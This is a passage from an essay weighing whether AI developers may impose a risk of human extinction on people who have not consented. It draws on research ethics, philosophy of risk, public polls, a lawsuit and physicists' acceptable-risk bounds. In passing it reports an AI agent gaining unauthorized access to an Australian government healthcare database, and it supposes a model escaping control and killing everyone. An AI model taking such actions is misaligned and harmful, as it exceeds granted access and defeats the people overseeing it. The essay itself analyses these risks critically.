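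A catastrophe that killed everyone would also end all research. Suppose humanity would otherwise go on learning for another 10,000 years, each worth the same. A one-year delay would then lose one ten-thousandth of the total, so even someone who cared only about knowledge should accept it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.01 percentage points. The numbers are invented, and a seventy-year-old researcher who wants to know the answer personally will not value the later years equally. Still, curiosity on behalf of humanity is a reason to be careful and a poor reason to hurry. The same is true of the claim in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that human dignity requires people to reduce their ignorance, since it sets no deadline.

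This reasoning needs a credible danger, not just a conceivable one. Stich observed that a rule against any activity that might end in catastrophe would forbid almost all research, since even experiments in artificial pollination might produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest. He added that leaving research undone can also end in disaster, for example if the climate changes and nobody knows how to adapt crops fast enough. The risk of famine would be a strong reason to hurry, but it is a different reason from curiosity. The benefits that AI companies promise are also a different reason, and what people would lose by getting them later has to be assessed separately.

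### What people can learn only by building

Waiting may not be harmless when the knowledge being delayed is about the risks themselves. Ronald Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, objected that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter required nearly perfect foresight, which people do not have. They normally learn about new technologies by trial and error. He quoted Sam Altman's view that OpenAI should release less powerful systems first and learn from them, to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right." He also cited the economist Robin Hanson, who asked why anyone would design controls before knowing much about how future systems would fail.

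Bailey supported this with a list of failed prophecies, including Bertrand Russell's 1963 estimate that the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because if a prophecy of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

The argument about learning is much better. As Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies, some faults appear only in systems capable of having them. It is safer to find these faults first in a weak system than in a strong one, and the Hugging Face break-in is a good example.

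But trial and error works only while people can survive the errors, and only if the failures of weaker systems resemble those of stronger ones. Nobody could safely use it to find out whether a system capable of taking over would do so. Hanson also thought it was too early for new controls because the failures were unknown, but the break-in has since revealed at least some of them. Someone who accepted his reasoning in 2023 should now be more willing to design controls.

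The need to learn by building is also a weak argument for the present speed. Developers who build a model partly to discover its faults need time to find those faults and work out their causes before they train a more capable one. If the next model arrives before anyone has understood the last, the developers have taken the risk of the experiment but missed much of what they could have learned from it.

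## May researchers put people at risk who have not agreed to it?

Medical researchers face stricter rules than most people about putting others at risk, because some of their predecessors did terrible things. In 1946 and 1947, American judges at Nuremberg tried Karl Brandt, who had been Hitler's doctor, and 22 others, many of them for experiments on prisoners. Their judgment included ten conditions for experimenting on people, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*.

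*The Nuremberg Code* begins with consent, which it calls "absolutely essential." The subject must be free to refuse and must know the experiment's purpose and the hazards to expect. Whoever runs the experiment has a personal duty to make sure of this.

Under the Nuremberg Code, even an experiment on consenting subjects should yield "fruitful results for the good of society, unprocurable by other methods," so a researcher who could learn the same thing from a simulation may not use people. The risk should also never exceed "that determined by the humanitarian importance of the problem." A cure for a common cancer would permit more risk than a cure for baldness, and curiosity about a question with no humanitarian importance would permit hardly any, even if all the subjects were volunteers.

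The judges did not say that the importance of research could replace consent. An AI company that cites the diseases it hopes to cure gives a reason to take the risk, but it still has to explain why people who never agreed to that risk should bear it.

### An application to the ethics board

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel compared the Nuremberg conditions with two later sets of rules, the Declaration of Helsinki and the Common Rule. American research ethics boards apply the Common Rule, checking, among other things, that the researchers have kept risks low, that the benefits justify the remaining risks, and that vulnerable subjects have extra protection.

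Suppose a frontier developer asked such a board for permission to train a model that its own staff thought might escape and kill everyone. All eight billion people alive would be subjects. The board would ask for the information sheet given to them, but none exists. It would ask about the children, prisoners and dementia patients among them, and how a subject could leave the study. It would also ask whether the company could learn the same things more safely, for instance by spending another year studying the models it already has. The board would probably return the application before considering the benefits.

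One Nuremberg condition rules out experiments that researchers have reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps where the researchers are subjects too. That exception might seem to help the company, because AI developers would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Sharing the risk is some evidence that they sincerely think it is worth taking, but other people may still object, just as a stranger in the back seat may object to a driver's speeding even though the driver is also risking his own life.

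In reality no board would see the application. The American rules apply mainly to research that the federal government conducts or funds, and training a model does not usually count as research on human subjects. Even when the rules apply, boards are supposed to ignore the possible long-range effects of applying what the researchers learn. That is sensible for a hospital committee judging a drug trial, but for some research those effects are the largest risk, and nobody on the committee has to consider them.

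The imaginary board would also have to refuse a coal-fired power station unless everyone downwind had consented in writing. Van de Poel, citing the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, points out that requiring everyone's consent gives each person a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. Because this rule would stop nearly everything, the board's refusal doesn't show that there is something especially wrong with AI.

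### New technology as an experiment on society

Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of using it. Google's computerized glasses were experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nobody can foresee all the effects of an experimental technology, so introducing it is an experiment on society, even if nobody calls it that. He starts from a dilemma described by David Collingridge: while a technology is new and easy to change, its effects are unknown, and by the time they are known, society depends on it too much to change it easily. Van de Poel proposes introducing new technologies gradually, watching what happens and being ready to change course.

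He drops the requirement of individual consent for such experiments. Besides the problem of the veto, it is hard to find everyone who might be affected, and the information they would need often does not exist yet. Unlike a patient who refuses a drug trial, a household that refuses cannot opt out of the effects of a nuclear meltdown. He therefore proposes sixteen conditions, which he regards as obligations that stronger reasons can override. He does not intend them as a checklist, but applying a few of them to AI is still instructive.

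Somebody must be able and willing to stop the experiment, and *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* treats this as part of what makes something a real experiment. OpenAI has shown some willingness to stop. In September 2026 Florida asked a court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and a spokesperson then said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. But a company can't stop something it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI did not discover the July break-in at Hugging Face until days after it happened, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the opening document in a lawsuit against several AI companies.

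Van de Poel also wants a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment. As of November 2026, Congress had not regulated AI and President Trump had encouraged the companies to police themselves on safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Declining to forbid something is weaker than approving it, although one could call this a democratic decision, since voters elected a president who favors speed and can elect a different one. American institutions also cannot approve the experiment on behalf of Brazilians or Nigerians.

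Research subjects must be able to withdraw, but refusing to use a chatbot does not always protect people from the risks of AI. The complaint lists an incident in which an AI agent gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database. Australians could not have protected their records by avoiding AI.

If the experiment does irreversible harm, the victims should receive compensation. The complaint cites Anthropic's warning to investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than the whole insurance industry could insure. Compensation would also be impossible if the catastrophe killed everyone.

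AI does better on van de Poel's condition that it be reasonable to expect social benefits. This condition is easy to meet because it does not require the benefits to outweigh the risks. He thinks people seldom know enough about a new technology to judge that. He is also wary of extreme scenarios such as "grey goo," in which tiny self-copying robots consume all the matter on the planet. He complains that this scenario distracted people from more likely problems with nanotechnology, so he might object to people using his conditions to argue against superintelligence. Like any form of trial and error, his conditions work only when people survive the failures.

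### A small risk to ten million people

Van de Poel worries that a majority might approve an experiment that sacrifices a few people for everyone else. Philosophers disagree about what those few are owed, and the disagreement is easiest to see in an example without AI.

Suppose a company wants to build a factory for a new medicine that will save 100 lives. The factory's fumes will give each of the ten million people in the surrounding city a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and nobody has asked whether they accept it.

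Someone who reasons by expected value would say the company should build the factory, because the fumes cause ten expected deaths and the medicine prevents 100. The company should also fit a filter if filters are cheap. Unlike a rule requiring everyone's consent, this reasoning takes the patients seriously. But if only the totals matter, the company could equally well pick ten residents and kill them to produce the same medicine, which most people think would be murder. Applying this reasoning to AI is also difficult because there are no agreed estimates of the harms and benefits.

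Believers in individual rights can easily explain why the murder is wrong. Each resident has a right not to be killed, and saving other people does not cancel it. It is harder to say whether this right covers a one-in-a-million chance of death. If it does, nobody may drive to work, because every trip puts pedestrians at risk. If it doesn't, the company may build the factory even though it is almost certain to kill somebody. (With ten million independent chances of one in a million, the probability that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000.) Robert Nozick, a strong defender of individual rights, worried about this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and considered allowing some risky acts if those who imposed the risk paid compensation.

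Contractualists ask whether the company could justify the factory to each resident. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person's objection is considered separately rather than added to others'. The answer therefore depends heavily on whether the objection comes from a man dying from the fumes or from a resident facing a tiny chance of dying. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues for judging the risk by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will die. If the 100 people saved will come from the same city, and nobody can tell in advance who they will be, the factory gives each resident a one-in-a-million chance of dying and a ten-in-a-million chance of being saved. Everyone's prospects improve, so nobody has a reasonable objection, although about ten of them will die. The same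 reasoning explains why a vaccine with a very rare fatal side effect can be acceptable.

It also seems to permit lethal experiments on children. If a disease threatened every child, a lottery to choose a few for such experiments might improve every child's chance of survival before the draw. Frick answers that a plan must be justifiable at each stage, and once the lottery has picked a child, nobody can justify the experiment to that child. He reaches the same verdict as the Nuremberg judges without requiring consent for every small risk.

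Frick's approach does not give one answer for AI, because people's prospects differ. Someone with a fatal illness may gain from faster development if it brings a cure in time, while a healthy ten-year-old can wait for the cure and has most of a life to lose. Whose objection is stronger depends on how much the faster pace adds to the danger and how likely the cure is.

Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may expose others to risk, and makes an exception when the exposure is part of an equitable social practice that benefits the person exposed. By this standard, driving is acceptable because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. The factory is acceptable if the residents can get the medicine when they fall ill, or if people elsewhere run similar risks for the residents' benefit. It is not acceptable if all the medicine goes abroad and the profits go to shareholders,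 even though it still saves 100 people for every ten it kills.

This seems the most useful of these views for judging AI, because it does not require unanimous consent but still takes into account what each person gets. Many people already benefit, since anyone with a phone can use capable models cheaply or for free. But that benefit seems too small to justify even a modest share in a risk of extinction, and people who do not train frontier models do not expose the developers to any comparable risk. A company that wanted to meet Hansson's condition would have to say how people in poor countries will get the cures it promises, and who will make sure that they do.

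If the factory instead emitted no fumes but had a one-in-a-million chance of exploding and killing all ten million residents, each resident's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same as before. Some people would prefer this factory, because almost certainly nobody would die. Others would think it much worse, because an explosion would leave nobody in the city to bury the dead or rebuild. It is hard to distinguish the two factories using a theory based only on each person's own risk. The fear about AI is mostly a fear of a single catastrophe like the explosion, in which everyone dies. Frick later argued, in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), that humanity's survival has a value of its own, beyond what it is worth to each person.

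### May anyone stake humanity?

Hans Jonas held that experiments are acts like any other. He went further in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, arguing that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. He allowed that a person may risk their own life, or even throw it away, but held that humanity has no right to commit suicide.

Jonas accepted that people constantly gamble with one another's interests, and he thought a statesman may in an extreme case risk his whole nation to prevent a terrible evil. He did not think anyone may take such a risk to improve things, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He thought most large technological ventures aim at improvement. Cures and economic growth would mostly count as improvements, so by his standard no amount of them could justify a real chance of extinction.

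Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) make a related legal argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. They concede that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but argue that the right to life, read together with the precautionary principle, already obliges states to regulate against that possibility. This duty is milder than Jonas's because a state could meet it without forbidding AI.

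The usual objection to Jonas is that doing nothing is also a gamble. If an asteroid or an engineered plague wiped out humanity, and a superintelligence could have prevented it, not building the superintelligence would also have gambled with humanity's existence. When both choices do this, Jonas's principle forbids both, so it cannot help us choose.

The objection is logically sound, but its strength depends on how large the other dangers are. Natural dangers seem to be small. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, and if nature had a 1 percent chance of wiping them out each century, the probability of lasting this long would be less than one in a trillion. This record somewhat understates the risk, because only a species that survived can look back on it. But mammal species typically last about a million years, which also suggests a low risk. Nuclear weapons and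 engineered diseases are too recent for the record to be much use in judging their risk. AI might help protect against them, though it might also help someone engineer a disease. Slowing AI development would postpone that help rather than prevent it.

Very small chances raise a different problem for Jonas, because his principle, taken literally, is open to Stich's objection that almost any research might conceivably end in catastrophe. He needs a level below which a chance of catastrophe no longer counts, and physicists have had to argue about where that level is.

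### What the public says it accepts

Opinion polls are an imperfect substitute for asking eight billion people for their consent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults think AI in the United States is developing too quickly, a quarter think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 adults for this poll on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The view was already common before the summer's incidents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 percent for February, though Pew also let people answer "not sure," and 16 percent did.

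Quinnipiac University asked a more alarming question that September: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser (2026) reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the sample as 1,202 adults and reports that 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

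Some of the 73 percent who were concerned do not expect a disaster. A person could reasonably be very concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction. In another poll in October, on the size of the risk, only 33 percent called the risk of extinction "high," according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

People can also mean different things by "too fast." In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone like him might be content with rapid progress in medicine. People also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults in which few wanted to stop AI completely and more wanted to slow it down, yet most thought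 the United States must develop it faster than China.

Polls also don't show how much people care. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters surveyed thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all the voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The title is a little unfair, because a voter may care about extinction and still doubt that any candidate would do much about it. But many people seem to say extinction is likely without having thought through what it would mean.

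None of this amounts to consent as the Nuremberg judges understood it. Consent requires a particular person to understand a particular risk and be able to refuse it. A poll collects quick answers from a sample of people who know their answers will have no effect. American adults are also only about one in thirty of the people at risk. Even if 90 percent of them were happy with the present pace, the other 10 percent would not have agreed to it, and neither would people in other countries.

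Polls are better evidence that consent is missing. Most people, asked directly, say that development is too fast. That makes it hard to believe that the public has tacitly accepted the risk, though a company might argue this because so many people use its products and so few protest. Using this year's chatbot also hardly amounts to accepting the dangers of a later and much more capable system.

### Asking a judge to stop it

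People who have not agreed to a risk can also go to court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and Irreplaceable Education Fund, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to halt development of the most advanced models. They rely heavily on the companies' own statements, such as Amodei's 25 percent estimate and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world." According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

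The legal basis is California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits say that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as their computer systems. People have long used public nuisance law against factories that poison the air. California courts ask whether the interference is substantial and unreasonable, not whether everyone affected has consented, and they weigh the seriousness of the harm against the usefulness of what the defendant is doing. A judge who reached that question would have to compare the danger of AI with its benefits, much as an ethics board would.

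The case may never get that far. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property, and exposure to a risk of extinction doesn't count as such a loss. The nonprofits say instead that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI.

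## How small a chance of catastrophe have physicists accepted?

Jonas's principle lacks an *acceptable risk bound*, the highest probability of catastrophe at which a project may still proceed. Before the first atomic test in 1945, and before starting up a collider on Long Island in 2000 and a larger one near Geneva in 2008, physicists asked whether their experiments might destroy the world. They went ahead each time, but only one of the people in charge is known to have named a figure for this bound, and he may have made it up.

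### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists at Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made the nitrogen nuclei move fast enough, two of them might collide and turn into carbon and oxygen, releasing energy that would heat more air and cause more collisions. The reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the meeting in a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. According to Nautilus, Oppenheimer took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe meanwhile studied the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely.

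Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after the test, so the wartime reasoning may have differed in detail. The fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses energy. The gain depends on how often nitrogen nuclei collide and react. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and emit it as radiation. This radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it.

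Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, even at low energies. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, which they found disquieting, but only bombs far larger than any under consideration could have made the air that hot. They also conceded a "distant probability" that air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

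Bethe (1946) was more confident in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He wrote that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, while the center of an ordinary star reaches about 20 million. Stars contain the same elements, and even there the most likely reactions take millions of years, far too slowly to cause an explosion. He treated the stars only as supporting evidence, since astronomers had worked out those temperatures from theory. His main argument was that experiments had always confirmed the theory of nuclear reactions at low energies. But he thought anyone who wanted to test an improved bomb would have to reconsider the question.

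At the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said he had worried instead that a part he had helped design might fail and leave the bomb a dud.

### Compton's three in a million

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes an interview with Compton that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if calculation had put the chance of vaporizing the Earth above about three in a million. She reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower and the work continued.

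About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed more people than that on an average day. Someone who counted only expected deaths among people then alive could therefore have accepted Compton's limit to end the war a day sooner.

Compton did not defend it that way. He told Buck it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind." This is hard to reconcile with accepting a three-in-a-million chance of doing so. Germany had also surrendered before the test in July 1945, so Nazi rule was no longer the alternative.

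Nobody knows where the number came from. Bethe wrote in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was simply impossible, and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000 he told the physicist Adrian Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head." Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that Buck misunderstood, since Compton seems never to have corrected her, though he lived for three more years. Kent also points out that LA-602 contains nothing from which anyone could work out a probability. (Retellings have added to the confusion. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.)

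Compton's figure is therefore very weak evidence of how great the danger was, but better evidence of how much danger a senior scientist would tolerate in wartime, in a project so secret that nobody outside it could object.

### Strangelets and the Moon

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. That summer the physicist Frank Wilczek, answering a reader's letter in *Scientific American*, mentioned one way such a machine might destroy the Earth. He called it "not plausible," but reporters began to ask questions, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The laboratory's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger. They finished by the end of September and saw no reason for delay.

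Wilczek had in mind a *strangelet*. The nuclei of ordinary atoms consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some theorists think that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable, and a strangelet would be a small lump of it. If a strangelet had a negative charge, it would attract ordinary nuclei, which are positive, and could absorb them and grow. It might convert the planet into a ball about 100 meters in radius.

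*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the final version of the panel's report by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four unlikely things that would all have to be true for this to happen. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, they would have to be most stable with a negative charge, and the collider would have to be able to make one. The last is especially doubtful because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace.

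The panel also had evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include iron nuclei, and the Moon has iron in its surface and no atmosphere to block them. Over five billion years, the Moon has undergone about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets at all often, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago.

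Unfortunately the Moon is not quite a fair test. A cosmic ray strikes a nucleus that is standing still, so anything it produces flies onward at great speed and would probably break up in the lunar soil. RHIC's two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest, and intact. The Moon's collisions also involve mostly iron, not gold. The panel's upper limit on the risk over ten years therefore depended on which collisions it counted as similar enough:

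- iron on iron at lower energies than RHIC's: 2 in 100 billion
- iron on iron at RHIC's energy: 1 in 100,000
- gold on iron at lower energies: 2 in a million
- gold on iron at RHIC's energy: no limit at all

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that sometimes meet nearly head-on in space, as the beams do in a collider. Any slow strangelets made in these collisions would drift into the gas from which stars form, and a star containing one would eventually explode like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of making a dangerous strangelet must be below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or at most 2 in 100 million for 2 × 10¹¹ collisions.

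Jaffe and colleagues saw a gap in this argument too. They noted that a strangelet might last long enough to start growing on Earth but decay before it could end up in a star. They thought this scenario was contrived, and they did not rely on the cosmic-ray argument because they considered the theoretical arguments sufficient.

### Would anyone approve 120 deaths?

Kent multiplied a two in 100 million chance of catastrophe by the six billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if the machine had been certain to kill 120 members of the public, say through radiation. By the same calculation, the panel's limit of 1 in 100,000 corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths.

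Kent said these figures are not forecasts. The astronomical evidence is consistent with no risk, and 120 is only the largest number of expected deaths that the supernova argument does not rule out. But he thought that anyone who relies on an upper limit alone should be willing to proceed even if the risk were as high as that limit.

The physicists had been careless about how much risk was acceptable. In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven panel said that even an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of catastrophe left "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent complained, the panel removed the phrase and wrote that it did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then authorized the experiments, partly because of the first version. Dar and colleagues had said it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their upper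 limit works out to 2 in a billion per year, which over 500 million years is consistent with one expected destruction of the Earth.

Kent derived his own limit on acceptable risk from British rules on radioactive waste, which allow a risk of about one in a million per year for accidents that would typically kill around five people. Killing everyone is about a billion times worse, so to be consistent, the limit should be a billion times lower, about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. He then lowered it to 10⁻²² per year to account for future people. If ten billion people at a time live for a hundred years each until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, there will be 10¹⁷ of them, ten million times as many as are alive at once.

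Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova argument, called it "absurd" to multiply the risk by the world's population. That is a weak reply, since people who insure against rare disasters reason similarly. Others at the laboratories suggested an "asteroid test," which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the risk of extinction by asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent answered that everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by saying they hardly changed the total.

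A better objection is that Kent's bounds leave out the benefits. Basic physics has sometimes led to discoveries that saved many lives, and RHIC's chance of doing so, though small, might have been much larger than 10⁻¹⁵. Kent largely accepts this, but replies that it would justify taking a risk, whereas the laboratories had said there was no risk worth mentioning. His argument about 120 deaths is more convincing than his exact limits, which depend on how far a rule for waste dumps can be extended. He also suggested, independently of both, that people should agree on the bound before anyone proposes the experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should take part in the debate. Brookhaven chose the panel itself, and a delay could have helped its European rival, CERN.

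### Black holes at CERN

People feared that CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. For RHIC, Wilczek had argued that colliders of the time could not make black holes, but advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be strong enough at very short distances for the LHC to make one. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted, but nobody had observed this.

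CERN commissioned a new safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs. However, black holes made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the planet, while slower ones from the collider might stay. The reviewers therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If stable black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, but astronomers can still see such stars.

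Ellis and colleagues found "no basis for any concerns" and gave no probability of disaster. Nobody has published one for black holes at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). But Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, said in a talk that the probability was below 10⁻⁴⁰. A probability that low would be well within even Kent's strictest bound, but nobody could be that sure of an argument.

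### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A calculated risk is only as good as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for mistakes:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster from an experiment at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a thousand times one in a thousand, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported risk.

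Almost all of that comes from the possibility of a mistake. Even if the physicists improved their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, or Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million. They would do better to have someone else check the work or find a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would need retracting if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physicists may be more careful, but the supernova argument takes about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing an error.

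The cosmic-ray argument for RHIC's safety had a flaw that the experts missed. It ignored that only people on surviving planets can look back, which also weakens the evidence from humanity's own long survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. They corrected for it by considering when planets form, and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

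American weapons designers made a worse mistake in 1954. They expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had left a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, out of their model, even though they understood the theory and knew the stakes. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and only one in 10,000 safety arguments as good as the collider's has a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 percent for the risk to be acceptable. They thought it would be overly bold to assume the chance was that low without further argument.

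This seems too hard on the LHC. How much danger remains after an argument fails depends on how plausible the danger was to begin with and on what other evidence there is. If a student makes a mistake in proving that kettles can't set fire to the sea, we shouldn't conclude that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they can. Ord and colleagues admit that the remaining danger is the hardest number to estimate, and they praise the LHC's defenders for offering several arguments, so that if one failed the next might still hold. Trinity also had more than one argument for its safety, and an error in LA-602 would not have affected Bethe's comparison with the stars. But Ord and colleagues' formula makes a one-in-a-quadrillion risk estimate very hard to believe if it rests on one clever argument.

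### Estimates for AI

The figures for AI are far larger. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will "kill all humans" within a decade above 10 percent, and the OpenAI safety researcher Marcus Williams says 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. In a 2022 survey described by AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Two researchers who call themselves AI optimists gave a lower estimate in 2023, about 1 percent for a catastrophic AI takeover. The 2022 and 2023 figures predate the agents of 2026.

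The table compares some of these numbers. The last column shows the expected deaths if the catastrophe killed everyone alive at the time.

| Source | What the number is | Probability | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, for Trinity | Most he would accept | 3 in a million | 7,000 |
| Dar and colleagues, for RHIC | Upper limit over ten years | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Kent | Most he would accept | 10⁻¹⁵ per year | 0.000006 per year |
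| Two AI optimists | Estimate | 1 percent | 80 million |
| Survey of AI researchers | Median estimate | 5 to 10 percent | 400 to 800 million |
| Hubinger | Estimate | Above 10 percent | Above 800 million |

The AI figures are judgments. Konopinski and his colleagues could compare energy gained with energy lost because they had a tested theory of nuclei. No comparable theory predicts what a superintelligence would want, or whether its developers could control it. AI also has no equivalent of the Moon, where the experiment has happened naturally billions of times and astronomers can see the results. The people giving estimates also answer different questions. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction within ten years, Williams assumes that governments and companies do nothing, and Amodei's 25 percent is for things going very badly, which need not mean that everyone dies.

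The figures may be too high. People who expect a disaster are more likely to go into AI safety, as Hubinger and Williams did, and reporters are more likely to quote them than colleagues who are not worried. National Review's editors suspect that the heads of the leading companies want regulation because it would protect their position. But people who work at these companies have money and careers that depend on the risk being tolerable. Many AI specialists are themselves alarmed, unlike the specialists at Brookhaven, who were calm when the public was alarmed.

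Rough figures can be good enough to act on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large trials to calculate the odds from, and NASA still had to decide whether to launch. Doing nothing about AI is also a decision, and whoever makes it relies on some estimate of the risk, even if they never write it down.

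Even if Hubinger's 10 percent is a thousand times too high, the true risk is one in 10,000, which is still more than 30 times Compton's limit. Compton was judging a single explosion, while Hubinger's figure covers everything that all AI developers do in a decade. But if 1,000 training runs shared a 10 percent risk equally, each would carry about one chance in 10,000, which is again more than 30 times Compton's limit.

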